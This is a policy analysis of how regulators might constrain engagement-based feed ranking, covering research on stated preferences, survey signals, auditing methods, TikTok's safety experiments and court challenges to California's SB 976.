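Users liked the tweets selected by Twitter's engagement-based ranking only slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and liked the political tweets it selected less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had found that its ranking made people spend more time on the site, but that extra time is poor evidence that the ranking gave people the political content they wanted.

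The engagement feed showed participants more of the other side's tweets, but they felt worse about their opponents after reading the tweets it selected.

#### A feed ranked by stated preference

The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the same set of tweets, which numbered about twenty at most. They took the ten the person most wanted to see and broke ties at random. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and contained fewer attacks on political opponents.

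Nearly all the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets that the reader disagreed with. A liberal would see fewer conservative tweets attacking liberals, but about as many liberal tweets attacking conservatives. The stated-preference feed was not statistically significantly better than the engagement feed at improving how readers felt about either side. Ranking tweets by what people say they want can therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it less one-sided.

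Breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility offers a partial solution. The average rating of about 0.5 means that people wanted to see most of the tweets, so there were often more than ten to choose from. When the researchers broke ties this way, the feed had far fewer attacks and did not show people more tweets from their own side. A platform could do the same without showing anyone a tweet they wanted less.

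The test of the third feed had important limitations. Engagement ranking had already selected about half the tweets in the pool, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. The researchers had each person's real answers, whereas a platform would have to predict most of them. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study measured their immediate reactions, which may not last.

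#### Replies and likes

A later study suggests that some engagement signals fit people's values much better than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 US users of X about their personal values, such as tradition, caring and independence. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts those users followed. They compared the two rankings of values using a correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders).

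The posts available from followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that X's ranking promoted among those posts correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats. In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was very slightly positive.

Users' likes and reposts fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the party. For replies, the correlation was only 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats, probably because people often reply in order to disagree. X had given predicted replies much more weight than likes, so it may have treated arguments as a sign that users wanted more of the same. Epstein and colleagues have not tested that explanation directly, and their data on users' own behaviour include only 961 likes, reposts and replies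 from 149 people. Still, the results suggest that a regulator should examine replies as closely as watch time.

### Retention when platforms add other signals

The review by Cunningham and colleagues grew out of a one-day workshop with 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. It covers what happens when a platform adds signals other than engagement, such as surveys, user controls and ratings of a post's quality. The workshop results have the same weakness as other company data, because participants chose what to share and the review often does not name their platforms. But the review separates what participants said from public evidence.

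It finds strong evidence that engagement ranking brings people back more often than a chronological feed. Facebook found in 2018 that time spent fell by 3% within ten days of a switch to a mostly chronological feed, and was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiment, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Twitter users whom the company kept on a chronological feed from 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. The ranked feeds in these tests also used signals other than engagement, so the figures do not isolate the effect of engagement ranking.

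Ranking by engagement may not be the best way to retain users, however. Participants generally believed that giving weight to quality increases long-term retention. Several platforms reported that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was linked to long-term retention, though others were not. As of its publication, the review had identified no clear public evidence on that link.

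Changes to ranking rarely had detectable effects on broad measures such as wellbeing or polarization. The effects were usually below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A simple two-group test needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 in each group for an effect of 0.01. One platform found it much easier to reduce a specific problem, such as strangers making unwanted contact with teenagers, than to improve general wellbeing.

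### Survey-trained ranking on Facebook Reels

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports the results of adding a survey-based signal to the ranking of Reels, Facebook's short videos. Meta asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate, from one to five, how well a video matches their interests. It trains a small model on the answers to predict how everyone else would respond. It then gives videos with high predicted ratings a modest boost in the ranking and moves those with low ones down.

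The new model replaced a set of rules for guessing people's interests from their behaviour. When the old rules marked a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. With the new model, they agreed 63.2% of the time. The new model also found 66.1% of the videos that users considered a match, up from 45.4%.

Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta says retention also improved but gives no figure.

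These results come from Meta, which had an incentive to publish a success. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the claim that listening to users must reduce a platform's engagement. They are less encouraging for a regulator, because more engagement could worsen compulsive use.

Meta's survey model takes the main ranking model's engagement predictions as inputs, so a ban on all use of viewing data would probably weaken it. This supports the earlier point that platforms need behavioural data to predict survey answers.

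### Why explicit signals can fail

#### Few people give them

Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users adjust any ranking control besides following accounts. Platforms can raise this share by making the controls easier to find, in one case tenfold. Defaults have a much larger effect. When Instagram let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left the numbers hidden when that was the default.

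Negative feedback is especially rare. Facebook found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Platforms predict the missing feedback, but these predictions can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between its predictions and people's survey answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation.

#### The answers are biased

Suppose 1,000 people watch a video and half of them enjoy it. If 4% of those who enjoyed it answer a survey and only 1% of the others do, the platform receives 20 good ratings and 5 bad ones. It would conclude that 80% of viewers were satisfied. Meta gives more weight to the answers of groups that respond less often, which helps if, say, young people tend to ignore surveys. This weighting can't fully correct the error if people ignore the survey because they disliked the video.

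Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. People answer differently when a platform asks whether a post made them angry than when it asks whether the post would make others angry. Asking whether something was "worth your time" sets such a low bar that most answers are favourable. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly positive options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

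A company can also choose a survey question because of the answers it gets. Several platforms have tried different wordings to find questions whose answers match their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company could use the same method to find an innocuous question whose answers would justify a more controversial decision to demote certain posts. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The demotion may have been sensible, but a regulator who accepts survey results should ask which other questions the company tried.

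Another weakness of controls is that organised groups can use them against others. Some people report or block accounts to reduce their reach. Platforms respond by limiting how much any one person's feedback counts.

#### Feedback buttons may do little

Mozilla tested YouTube's controls in a 2022 study called *Does This Button Work?* More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting recommended videos. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, or no feedback for the control group. Mozilla then used a model to count later recommendations that resembled the rejected videos.

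| Feedback sent to YouTube | Share of unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even with the best control, more than half of the unwanted recommendations still got through. YouTube objected that it does not intend its controls to block whole topics, because that could create echo chambers. This is a fair point about a button that rejects one video, but a user who taps "not interested" probably expects it to cut unwanted recommendations by more than about a ninth. The European Commission has made a similar complaint about TikTok's version of the button.

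The same feedback can be useful when a platform combines it across many people. Facebook built a model in 2022 to predict whether someone would dislike a post, using signals such as taps on the "X" in the post's corner. Adding the model to the ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and reduced inflammatory viral content by 8 to 10%.

Companies also decide whether these buttons exist. Facebook added a "Not Interested" button to Reels in October 2025, as Tubefilter's *Meta's TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025) reported. In June 2026, YouTube replaced the dislike button on its short videos with a heart, according to PPC Land. A law that gives priority to explicit signals should therefore require platforms to let users reject content. It should also set a minimum effect that rejections must have on recommendations, which Mozilla's method could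 measure.

### Goodhart's law

Many of these cases fit Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about British monetary policy.

Selection can make an engagement signal misleading even when nobody tries to cheat. Suppose a site has 90 ordinary videos that people watch for five minutes each, and 70% of viewers enjoy them. It also has ten that promise a surprise and never deliver it. People watch those for eight minutes each, but only 20% enjoy them. If the site recommends the ten videos with the longest viewing times, it picks all ten of these, and average enjoyment falls from 65% across the site to 20% among the recommendations. Facebook found a similar pattern in 2020, when users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it was among the 1 or 2% with the greatest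 reach.

Content creators also adapt to the signals a platform uses. After YouTube's 2012 change, some creators shortened their videos so that viewers would finish them, while others made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that the tactic could backfire. In 2019 Facebook found that people in Kosovo and Macedonia were running many of the most popular pages for Black, Christian and Native American users in the United States. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement.

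A measure can remain useful after it becomes a target, contrary to a strict reading of Goodhart's law. Twitter's users still slightly preferred its engagement-ranked tweets overall, and likes on X still reflected people's values. The measures failed mainly for political posts and for the posts with the greatest reach. This evidence favours limiting a signal where it fails over banning it everywhere.

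Goodhart's law also applies to surveys. Meta trained its Reels model on answers to one question and then reported better answers to what appears to be much the same question. Those answers would likely have improved whether or not people were better off. Rule violations also fell, which is more independent evidence, but the fall was small. A stronger test would be to ask users a question the model was not trained to predict, such as whether they regretted the time they spent.

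The length of a test can also affect which signal appears to work. Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before launching it. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a holdout group. Facebook removed some of its quality signals, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month they saw about 0.4% more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active. A two-week test would probably have favoured the worse feed in both cases. A regulator who asks a platform to prove that a new signal is harmful or too costly should therefore require at least three months of data, and preferably a year.

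## Checking that a platform complies

A regulator can check a platform's compliance in six main ways, listed roughly from least to most demanding. An inspector should usually follow this order and stop once the evidence settles the question, because the later checks cost more and involve more people.

| Check | What it can verify | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written disclosure | The stated objective, the declared inputs, the safeguards on paper | Whether the statements are true |
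| Code and weights | Inputs the software reads, the scoring formula, the weight on each engagement proxy | What a trained model has inferred, and the feed's effect on people |
| Logs of past experiments | The objective in practice, from the results that decided past changes | Anything the company never tested |
| Artificial accounts | How the feed responds to one input or engagement signal | How many real users get such a feed |
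| Donated user data | Outcomes: what real people saw | Why they saw it |
| Required experiments | The effect of a ranking change on users | Slow effects, and changes in what people post |

### Duties and powers under the DSA

Five articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) support these checks on the largest platforms:

- Article 34 requires a platform to assess its systemic risks at least once a year. The risks fall into four groups: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and wellbeing.
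- Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce those risks.
- Article 37 requires the platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.
- Article 40 requires it to give regulators the data they need to check compliance, and to give approved researchers data for studying systemic risks.
- Article 72 lets the Commission order access to a platform's databases and algorithms, and explanations of them, as Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* sets out. The Commission can also order the platform to keep documents.

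The law firm Slaughter and May objects that Articles 34 and 35 rely on "self-incrimination", because a company that earns money from engagement has to explain why its product is dangerous. The firm would have expected the law or official guidance to define the risks clearly. This criticism is fair, because a company that is allowed to define "harm to wellbeing" can also decide what to measure.

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) proposes that auditors turn each broad risk into a scenario that names the person affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect. For example, the ranking of a social media timeline might show a young adult in a personal crisis far too many posts about self-harm. The auditor then picks the measurements that best test the scenario and publishes enough detail for others to repeat them. Without such a procedure, Meßmer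 and Degeling expect "audit-washing", in which platforms use audits to make their practices look legitimate. A regulator could reduce that danger by writing the most important scenarios itself.

### Written disclosure: TikTok's 2025 risk assessment

TikTok's 2025 risk assessment under Article 34 shows what a written report can leave out. TikTok's main safeguard against repeated exposure is dispersion, which applies to videos that TikTok allows.

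TikTok's evidence concerns videos that it does not allow. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) reports that between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities, all after user reports. According to Isola, TikTok used removals like these to support its "Medium" rating of the risk that remains after its safeguards.

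TikTok's removal figures don't show whether dispersion works. Even if TikTok deleted every rule-breaking video within a minute, a teenager could still watch forty permitted dieting videos in an evening. Dispersion could also work perfectly in a month when TikTok removed nothing. The figures are hard to interpret even as evidence about rule-breaking videos, since a rise could mean that users reported more of them or that people uploaded more.

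Other parts of the assessment are just as hard to check. TikTok rates long sessions, repeated exposure and social comparison together in one category, so a reader cannot tell how it rated repetition alone. It does not disclose how many similar videos it allows in a row. It reports that 2,619,937 EU users had filtered out hashtags or keywords as of March 2025, but not whether the unwanted videos stopped appearing. ECNL (2026), a European legal non-profit, found the same problem in the part on fundamental rights, where TikTok again rates the remaining risk as "Medium" without showing how it reached that rating.

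A regulator could ask for a figure that measures what the safeguard is meant to change. For example, TikTok could report the share of users aged 13 to 17 who saw more than ten weight-loss videos in a day, with and without dispersion. But Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, warns that companies can game metrics they know a regulator will publish.

Written reports are still worth requiring because they commit a company to an account that inspectors can test later. The Commission's case on TikTok's "rabbit holes" relies partly on risks that TikTok itself identified. Open Terms Archive's *DSA Systemic Risks Reports Archive* keeps independent copies of these reports and tracks changes platforms make after publication, which makes it harder for them to revise embarrassing passages unnoticed.

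### Code and weights

Inspecting code is the most direct way to check a rule on inputs or on the weights of engagement proxies. If a law bars viewing time from the ranking score, an inspector can look for that term in the formula. If the law bars an input, the inspector can check that it is not among the fields the model uses.

She cannot tell from the code what a trained model has inferred from the remaining inputs. Engineers write the software that trains the model, but the model's predictions depend on a huge set of numbers learned from data, and nobody can read a user's probable sex or illness from those numbers. In the earlier postcode example, the code would contain no field for membership of group X, yet the ad would still go mostly to X. She also cannot tell from the code how a feed affects its users.

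An inspector can do more with the trained model itself. She can blank out one input, run the model again and count how many posts change position. She can also try to predict a protected trait from the model's numerical summary of each user. If the predictions are accurate, the summary contains information about the trait, but she would need another test to find out whether the ranking uses it.

The inspector also has to confirm that the company runs the code it handed over. One way is to choose past visits to the feed at random, rerun the ranking with the data available at the time and compare the result with what the users saw. If the company had run different code for 5% of visits, a random sample of 100 would include at least one of those visits more than 99% of the time. This works only if the company kept accurate records, so the Commission's power to order it to preserve documents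 is useful.

A recommender system rarely consists of a single ranking model. Meßmer and Degeling count at least six YouTube features that recommend content in some way, including the homepage, search and autoplay, and point out that they are separate technical products. An inspector should therefore begin with a full list of the models and what each one optimises.

### Logs of past experiments

Platforms test most changes on some users first, and their records show which results led managers to approve or reject a change. These records are probably the best evidence of a company's objective in practice. If a company says that it balances wellbeing against revenue, the records show how much revenue it gave up when the two conflicted.

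According to documents from US lawsuits against TikTok, for example, when the company developed tools to help people manage their screen time, its leadership set "guardrail" metrics, which initially required that the tools reduce use by no more than 5%. The top tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent at least 242 minutes a day on the app, and Chapman and Steinberg calculate that a 5% cut would save someone at that level about 12 minutes. In TikTok's tests, the tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. One employee commented that the change might also reduce advertising revenue.

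TikTok had set a minimum for engagement and improved wellbeing only when engagement stayed above it. A wellbeing rule would instead set a minimum for wellbeing and let the platform increase engagement only if it met that minimum. An inspector who read only the ranking formula would not have found TikTok's engagement minimum, because it limited which features the company could launch.

These documents have weaknesses as evidence. Most of those released so far support the plaintiffs, and the companies have not had a full chance to present other evidence. Some are several years old. A regulator with the complete log would avoid the selection bias, but the log would still cover only what the company chose to test.

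The law should specify what a log must contain. Two US senators sent TikTok 13 questions about one of its experiments in August 2026, and their letter, published by the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026), works well as a template. Adapted for a regulator, it would require a company to record:

- the start and end dates, and the purpose of the test;
- the number of people in each group, and the number of minors by age;
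- how the company selected them;
- every metric it used, including revenue;
- any assessment of the risks before the test began;
- who approved the test;
- the results, including any effect on the harm.

The senators also asked whether TikTok had ever dropped or changed a safety feature because it might reduce engagement. A regulator should ask every platform this, since a feature that never launched does not appear in the live code.

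### Artificial accounts

Investigators can create accounts, operate them from a script and record what the feed recommends. The Independent's *TikTok’s ‘thermonuclear’ algorithm showed self-harm and eating disorder content to vulnerable users* describes a test in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, created accounts for fictional teenagers in four countries. Some had usernames that referred to weight loss. The Center used the accounts to watch and like relevant videos, and TikTok recommended harmful content within seconds of login.

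An investigator can use scripts to control accounts and change one thing at a time. To test a ban on viewing time, she could run two new accounts that never like or comment. One watches every dieting video to the end, while the other leaves each after two seconds. If the first account then receives many more dieting videos across repeated trials, viewing time or something closely related to it still affects the ranking. The test could not distinguish seconds watched from related signals, such as whether the user finished the video, so a rule that allows one and bans the other would also require an inspection of the model.

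Tests with scripted accounts show that a feed can produce a harmful run of videos but not how often it does, because very few real teenagers may behave like an account that likes every sad video. Platforms may also learn to recognise test accounts and treat them differently. Good tests also take time to build. Martin reports that the Commission spent two and a half years developing its tools.

#### Comparing pairs of users

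Cen and Shah turn this kind of comparison into a formal test. The test suits any rule that requires similar feeds for two users who differ in a particular way, such as sexual orientation. The auditor gives the ranking software two invented profiles and receives a feed for each. She doesn't need the code or any real user's data, but the platform must let her run the software this way.

She then checks whether the two feeds differ by more than chance would explain. For a feed described by a single number, the pair fails if:

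(a − b)² × I ≥ (2/m) × c

Here a and b are the estimates from the two feeds, m is the number of items in each feed, and I is how much information one item gives about the number being estimated. The cut-off c limits how often the test wrongly fails a compliant platform. For a limit of 5%, c is 3.84.

Suppose the rule is that a user's sex must not affect how many engineering job ads they see. The auditor collects 100 ads for each profile, and engineering jobs make up 20% of the woman's ads and 30% of the man's. For a share a, I is 1 ÷ (a × (1 − a)), which is 6.25 for the woman's share of 0.2. The left side is 0.1² × 6.25 = 0.0625 and the right side is 0.02 × 3.84 = 0.0768, so the pair passes. With the same shares in 400 ads per profile, the right side would be 0.0192 and the pair would fail. A rule that uses this test should therefore set a minimum number of items, so that a platform can't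 pass just because the auditor collected too few.

The number of pairs also matters. If the auditor tests 100 independent pairs and fails the platform if any pair fails, a fully compliant platform has a 99% chance of failing. Cen and Shah instead let the auditor tolerate a share of failed pairs. If she tolerates ten failures in 100, the chance of a false accusation falls to about 1%.

They prove that when a pair of feeds passes and both feeds are long enough, a user's later decisions would reveal almost nothing about which feed the user had seen. This guarantee is strong because the auditor doesn't need to know how anyone makes decisions.

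The test depends, though, on choosing the right pairs of profiles. If the profiles differ only in the field for sex, software that doesn't use that field will pass even if it targets ads by postcode or browsing history. Cen and Shah note that an auditor can change the stand-in variables too, but they leave open how to construct such profiles. To check an outcome limit on ads, the auditor could draw realistic histories from men and women who agree to share them. The test also doesn't measure quality, so two feeds equally full of dieting videos would pass.

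#### Measuring what a user can change

A regulator may want to know whether a user can escape from a run of similar videos. The feed's average variety does not show this, because it describes only the current feed and not what would change it. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines a causal audit metric by three choices: what the auditor changes, which result she observes and how she converts it into a number.

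To check a rule on "not interested" buttons, the auditor could have one account reject every dieting video for a week while an identical account rejects none. She would then count the dieting videos each account received in the following week and calculate the percentage reduction.

Sharma and colleagues develop two kinds of metric. Reachability measures how far a user can raise the chance of receiving a chosen item by changing their own ratings. Stability measures how little other people can alter that user's recommendations by changing theirs. They track both over several rounds of recommendations, which matters for a button whose effect may wear off. An auditor with access to the model can calculate which changes in ratings would have the largest effect, while an auditor without access has to search by trial and error.

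Experiments on research models suggest that reach and stability can conflict. A standard model that predicts ratings from a short list of numbers for each user and item gave users more reach, but less stability, than a more complex neural network. Lawmakers drafting a "user control" rule should therefore specify whether it also protects people from organised groups that try to manipulate their feeds.

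### Donated user data

Real users can share what their feeds showed them, either through a browser extension, as in several of the experiments on X, or by requesting their data from the platform and passing it on. This is the most direct outside check on an outcome limit, because it records what people were actually shown. Article 40 could add data on people who would never volunteer.

A complete history can show a pattern that averages hide. In 2023, TikTok reviewed the account of the 16-year-old in its control group. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, he had seen 7,563 videos in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. Of these, 73% had themes such as sadness or mental-health struggles but did not break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke them. A count of removed videos would have missed most of this exposure.

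Donated data are less reliable for estimating how common such feeds are. Suppose 1% of users receive more than 50 sad videos a day. A random sample of 2,000 people would include about 20 of them, and the estimate would usually fall between 0.6% and 1.4%. But if these users were half as likely as others to volunteer, the estimate from donated data would be about 0.5%, and recruiting more volunteers would not correct the error. The regulator could use the platform's records to check how much the volunteers differ from other users in age and time spent.

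Even a perfect sample of what users see cannot show why they saw it. A feed full of dieting videos may result from the ranking model, the accounts a person follows or their searches.

### Required experiments

To find out what a ranking change does to people, a regulator needs an experiment that randomly gives some users the new feed and keeps a holdout group on the old one. Article 72 of the Digital Services Act gives the Commission access to data and algorithms but does not mention a power to order new experiments, so legislators who want a regulator to have that power should state it explicitly.

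#### How many people an experiment needs

The number depends mainly on the size of the effect, d, measured in standard deviations:

people in each group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

This formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. A significant result must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and to have an 80% chance of getting one, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, or 2.8 in total. With n people in each group, the standard error is √(2/n), so d = 2.8 × √(2/n). Solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² ÷ d², or about 15.7 ÷ d².

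| Effect, in standard deviations | People in each of two equal groups | Holdout group, if the other group is very large |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 780 |
| 0.02 | 39,200 | 19,600 |

Detecting an effect one-fifth as large requires 25 times as many people. Most academic studies of feeds can therefore detect only fairly large effects, while a platform can detect tiny ones. The last column applies when a company launches a change for everyone except a small group, because almost all of the error then comes from that group.

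The figures count only people who provide a result. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the number of responses to the last survey was about 22% of the number of people who signed up. At that rate, a test for an effect of 0.02 would have to recruit about 176,000 people per group. Measures that the platform records automatically, such as how often it shows similar videos, avoid most of this loss.

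Measuring changes in rare harms also requires large groups. To detect a fall from 1% to 0.8% in the share of users who report a serious problem, an experiment needs about 35,000 people in each group. If the rule protects teenagers, all of those people have to be teenagers.

#### TikTok's holdout group

TikTok's review of the 16-year-old's account also described the experiment that had left him without the safeguard. The control group was 10% of US users, about 15 million people, including minors. TikTok put the boy in it on 25 January 2022, and he died within a month. *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026) quotes the review as describing the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

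TikTok told Bloomberg that the test was routine and that it has since refined its testing. New York's attorney general has added the test to a lawsuit against the company. In a court filing, TikTok confirmed that it runs tests in which some users keep "the original experience", but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them, according to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026).

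There is a reasonable case for holdout groups in general, because nobody can know whether a safeguard works without comparing people who have it with people who don't. The main complaint about TikTok's risk assessment is that it contains no such evidence. But the purpose given in the review was to measure the effect on use. That helps the company judge how much use it loses to a safeguard, which is a poor reason to leave a child without one. A regulator should allow a holdout from a safety measure only if the test's main outcome is the harm the measure is meant to reduce.

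The holdout group was also far larger than necessary. With 15 million people in it and the other 90% of users for comparison, TikTok could have detected an effect smaller than 0.001 standard deviations. A holdout of 19,600 would have been enough to detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. The original test could last up to a year, and TikTok's review recommended a limit of seven days and a group of under 1% of users. But by TikTok's own estimate, 1% of its users in the United States was at least 1.8 million people, about 90 times the 19,600 needed. A rule should therefore cap the number of people rather than the percentage.

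The time limit is harder to set. A one-week test reduces the risk to each person, but some ranking changes that look harmful after a few weeks look beneficial after several months. One solution is to give everyone a basic safeguard and randomly vary its strength, for example by allowing three similar videos a day in one group and six in the other. Such a test can run longer because everyone has some protection. Another solution is to exclude the highest-risk people and material. A former leader in TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the test should have left out minors and content such as suicide videos.

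New York also alleges that TikTok ran placebo tests. According to *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026), thousands of users, including teenagers and children, turned on a tool for resetting their recommendations in 2023 and received a version that did nothing. The lawsuit says TikTok compared these users with those whose tool worked, looking at time spent on the app and the effect on advertising revenue. An employee had objected that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give people control. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations.

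Mozilla's study of YouTube also gave its control group a button that sent YouTube no feedback, but those people had volunteered for research. The users in New York's complaint had asked for help with their feeds and, if the allegation is true, believed they had received it. A regulator should bar platforms from faking a safety control that a user has turned on. A platform can still measure the control's effect by offering it to different users at different times.

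## Legal limits on each kind of rule

What a legislator chooses to regulate affects whether courts uphold the rule. In the United States, most challenges to feed rules depend on whether a feed is speech, which the First Amendment protects. In the European Union, courts usually accept that a rule restricts a company's rights and ask whether the restriction is proportionate to its aim.

### What Moody v. NetChoice left open

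*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, argued that the laws interfered with the platforms' own speech. The US Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that Facebook and YouTube make protected editorial choices when they apply their content standards to their main feeds.

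In a footnote, the majority declined to address feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Calvert (2026) recounts in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* that Justice Amy Coney Barrett separately asked about software that automatically shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

If such a feed is not speech, a state needs little justification to regulate it. If it is speech, a content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must serve an important interest without being much broader than necessary. A rule that depends on a post's topic or message faces strict scrutiny. The state must then show that it chose the least restrictive way to achieve a compelling aim, and few laws meet that standard.

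### The challenges to California's SB 976

NetChoice challenged SB 976, California's law on personalised feeds for minors, soon after it passed. At the end of 2024 a federal trial judge, Edward Davila, left the feed rules in place. He doubted that a feed based only on a user's past activity conveys any message.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, mostly agreed in September 2025. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Nelson (2025) wrote for the court that some personalised feeds may be expressive while others are not. An algorithm that carries out human editorial directions is more likely to be protected than one that only gives users what they seem to want. Because NetChoice challenged the whole law, it had to show that the law's unconstitutional uses substantially outweighed its valid ones across all the services it covers. NetChoice did not show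 this, and it could not argue about individual feeds unless its members took part in the case.

The court also reached three conclusions that matter to drafters:

- The definition of an "addictive feed" is clear enough because it lists the data a platform may not use. A law that simply prohibited "addictive" algorithms might have been too vague.
- A rule that hid the number of likes from minors was content-based and probably unconstitutional, because it stopped platforms from communicating a particular fact.
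- A rule that made minors' accounts private by default was content-neutral and survived intermediate scrutiny.

The like-count ruling concerns what a platform displays. It does not establish that a platform has a right to use likes for ranking.

Davila had also blocked the annual reports on how many minors use each service and how many have a parent's consent, and California did not appeal. Those reports would have provided evidence on defaults, which is unavailable for now.

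#### The August 2026 order

Meta, Google and TikTok then brought their own cases, with evidence about their own software. Meta (2025) argued in its complaint that its feeds are the kind of edited compilation that *Moody* protects. On 5 August 2026, Davila refused to block the feed rules while the cases continue (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

Davila divided ranking into two stages. In the first, a platform applies written standards that express a moral judgment, such as a ban on hate speech. In the second, a model predicts what each user will find interesting. Davila called the resulting feed "merely a mirror" of the user's own perceived interests. A company shows someone cat videos because its model predicts that they will interest that person, not because its managers think cats are good. He also held that employees' decision to maximise engagement is not expressive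 in itself.

EPIC (2026), a privacy group that supported California, likewise describes the features that maximise engagement as a content-agnostic choice.

Calvert objects that programmers make an editorial choice when they build software to find what will interest readers, and that a choice need not be moral to deserve protection. The comparison with a newspaper is a good one, because an editor who prints a crossword because readers enjoy it is still editing. But the editor has looked at the crossword, while a ranking model may rely only on data showing that similar users finished similar videos.

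The two stages are also harder to separate than Davila suggests, because companies put judgments about quality into the ranking itself, as YouTube did with its raters and Facebook did with angry reactions. SB 976 would still let companies apply those judgments to every minor's feed as long as they did so without using personal data, which is a strong argument for the law whether or not some ranking is speech.

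The platforms' best precedent may be *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's limits on using data about doctors' prescriptions to market drugs. Under *Sorrell*, a restriction on data can be a restriction on speech. Davila distinguished the case because drug marketing already had a message, which the data made more persuasive, while he found no such message in the feeds. That reasoning helps defend rules on feeds but not rules on ads, because every ad has a message. An American copy of the EU's ban on targeting ads with sensitive data could therefore face a harder challenge than SB 976.

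#### The rights of teenagers

Users also have free-speech rights, including a right to receive information. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and two other organisations filed a brief arguing that a California law wrongly makes teenagers get a parent's permission before they can see recommended posts (Mackey, 2026, *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*).

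Davila answered that minors can still search for anything on the platform. This is only a partial answer, because people can't search for something they don't know exists. A teenager who has never heard of a small support group for her illness might find it only through a recommendation. A legislator could reduce this burden by allowing recommendations based on topics the user has chosen.

#### The position in December 2026

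The three companies appealed. On 21 August, Davila refused to suspend the feed rules during the appeal because the companies had not shown that compliance would cause irreparable harm (MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026)). Meta then told the Ninth Circuit that it would have to "fundamentally transform its services" (MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026)). California argued in its 6 October response that personalised feeds are addictive and harm children (MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026)).

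The August order therefore lets California enforce the feed rules unless the Ninth Circuit intervenes. Davila warned that further evidence could still show that they are unconstitutional. The age-check duty, which begins in January 2027, may face another challenge because the Ninth Circuit found in 2025 that it was too early to judge it.

*Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) says the order gives other states a template. New York's law has a similar definition, but Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind federal courts in New York.

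Two other appeals rulings in 2026 also favoured states. In March the Ninth Circuit threw out most of an injunction against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a broader law on services that children use, according to Reuters' *US appeals court voids most of injunction* (2026). In June the Sixth Circuit sided with Ohio on a law restricting minors' use of social media, a decision that Masnick and Gellis' site Techdirt attributes to a "moral panic". Neither law singles out personalised feeds, so these rulings are better evidence of judges' general sympathy for child-safety laws than of their views on ranking.

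### Section 230, recommendations and design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of material that someone else provides, and it overrides conflicting state laws. It matters most when a rule makes a platform liable for harm.

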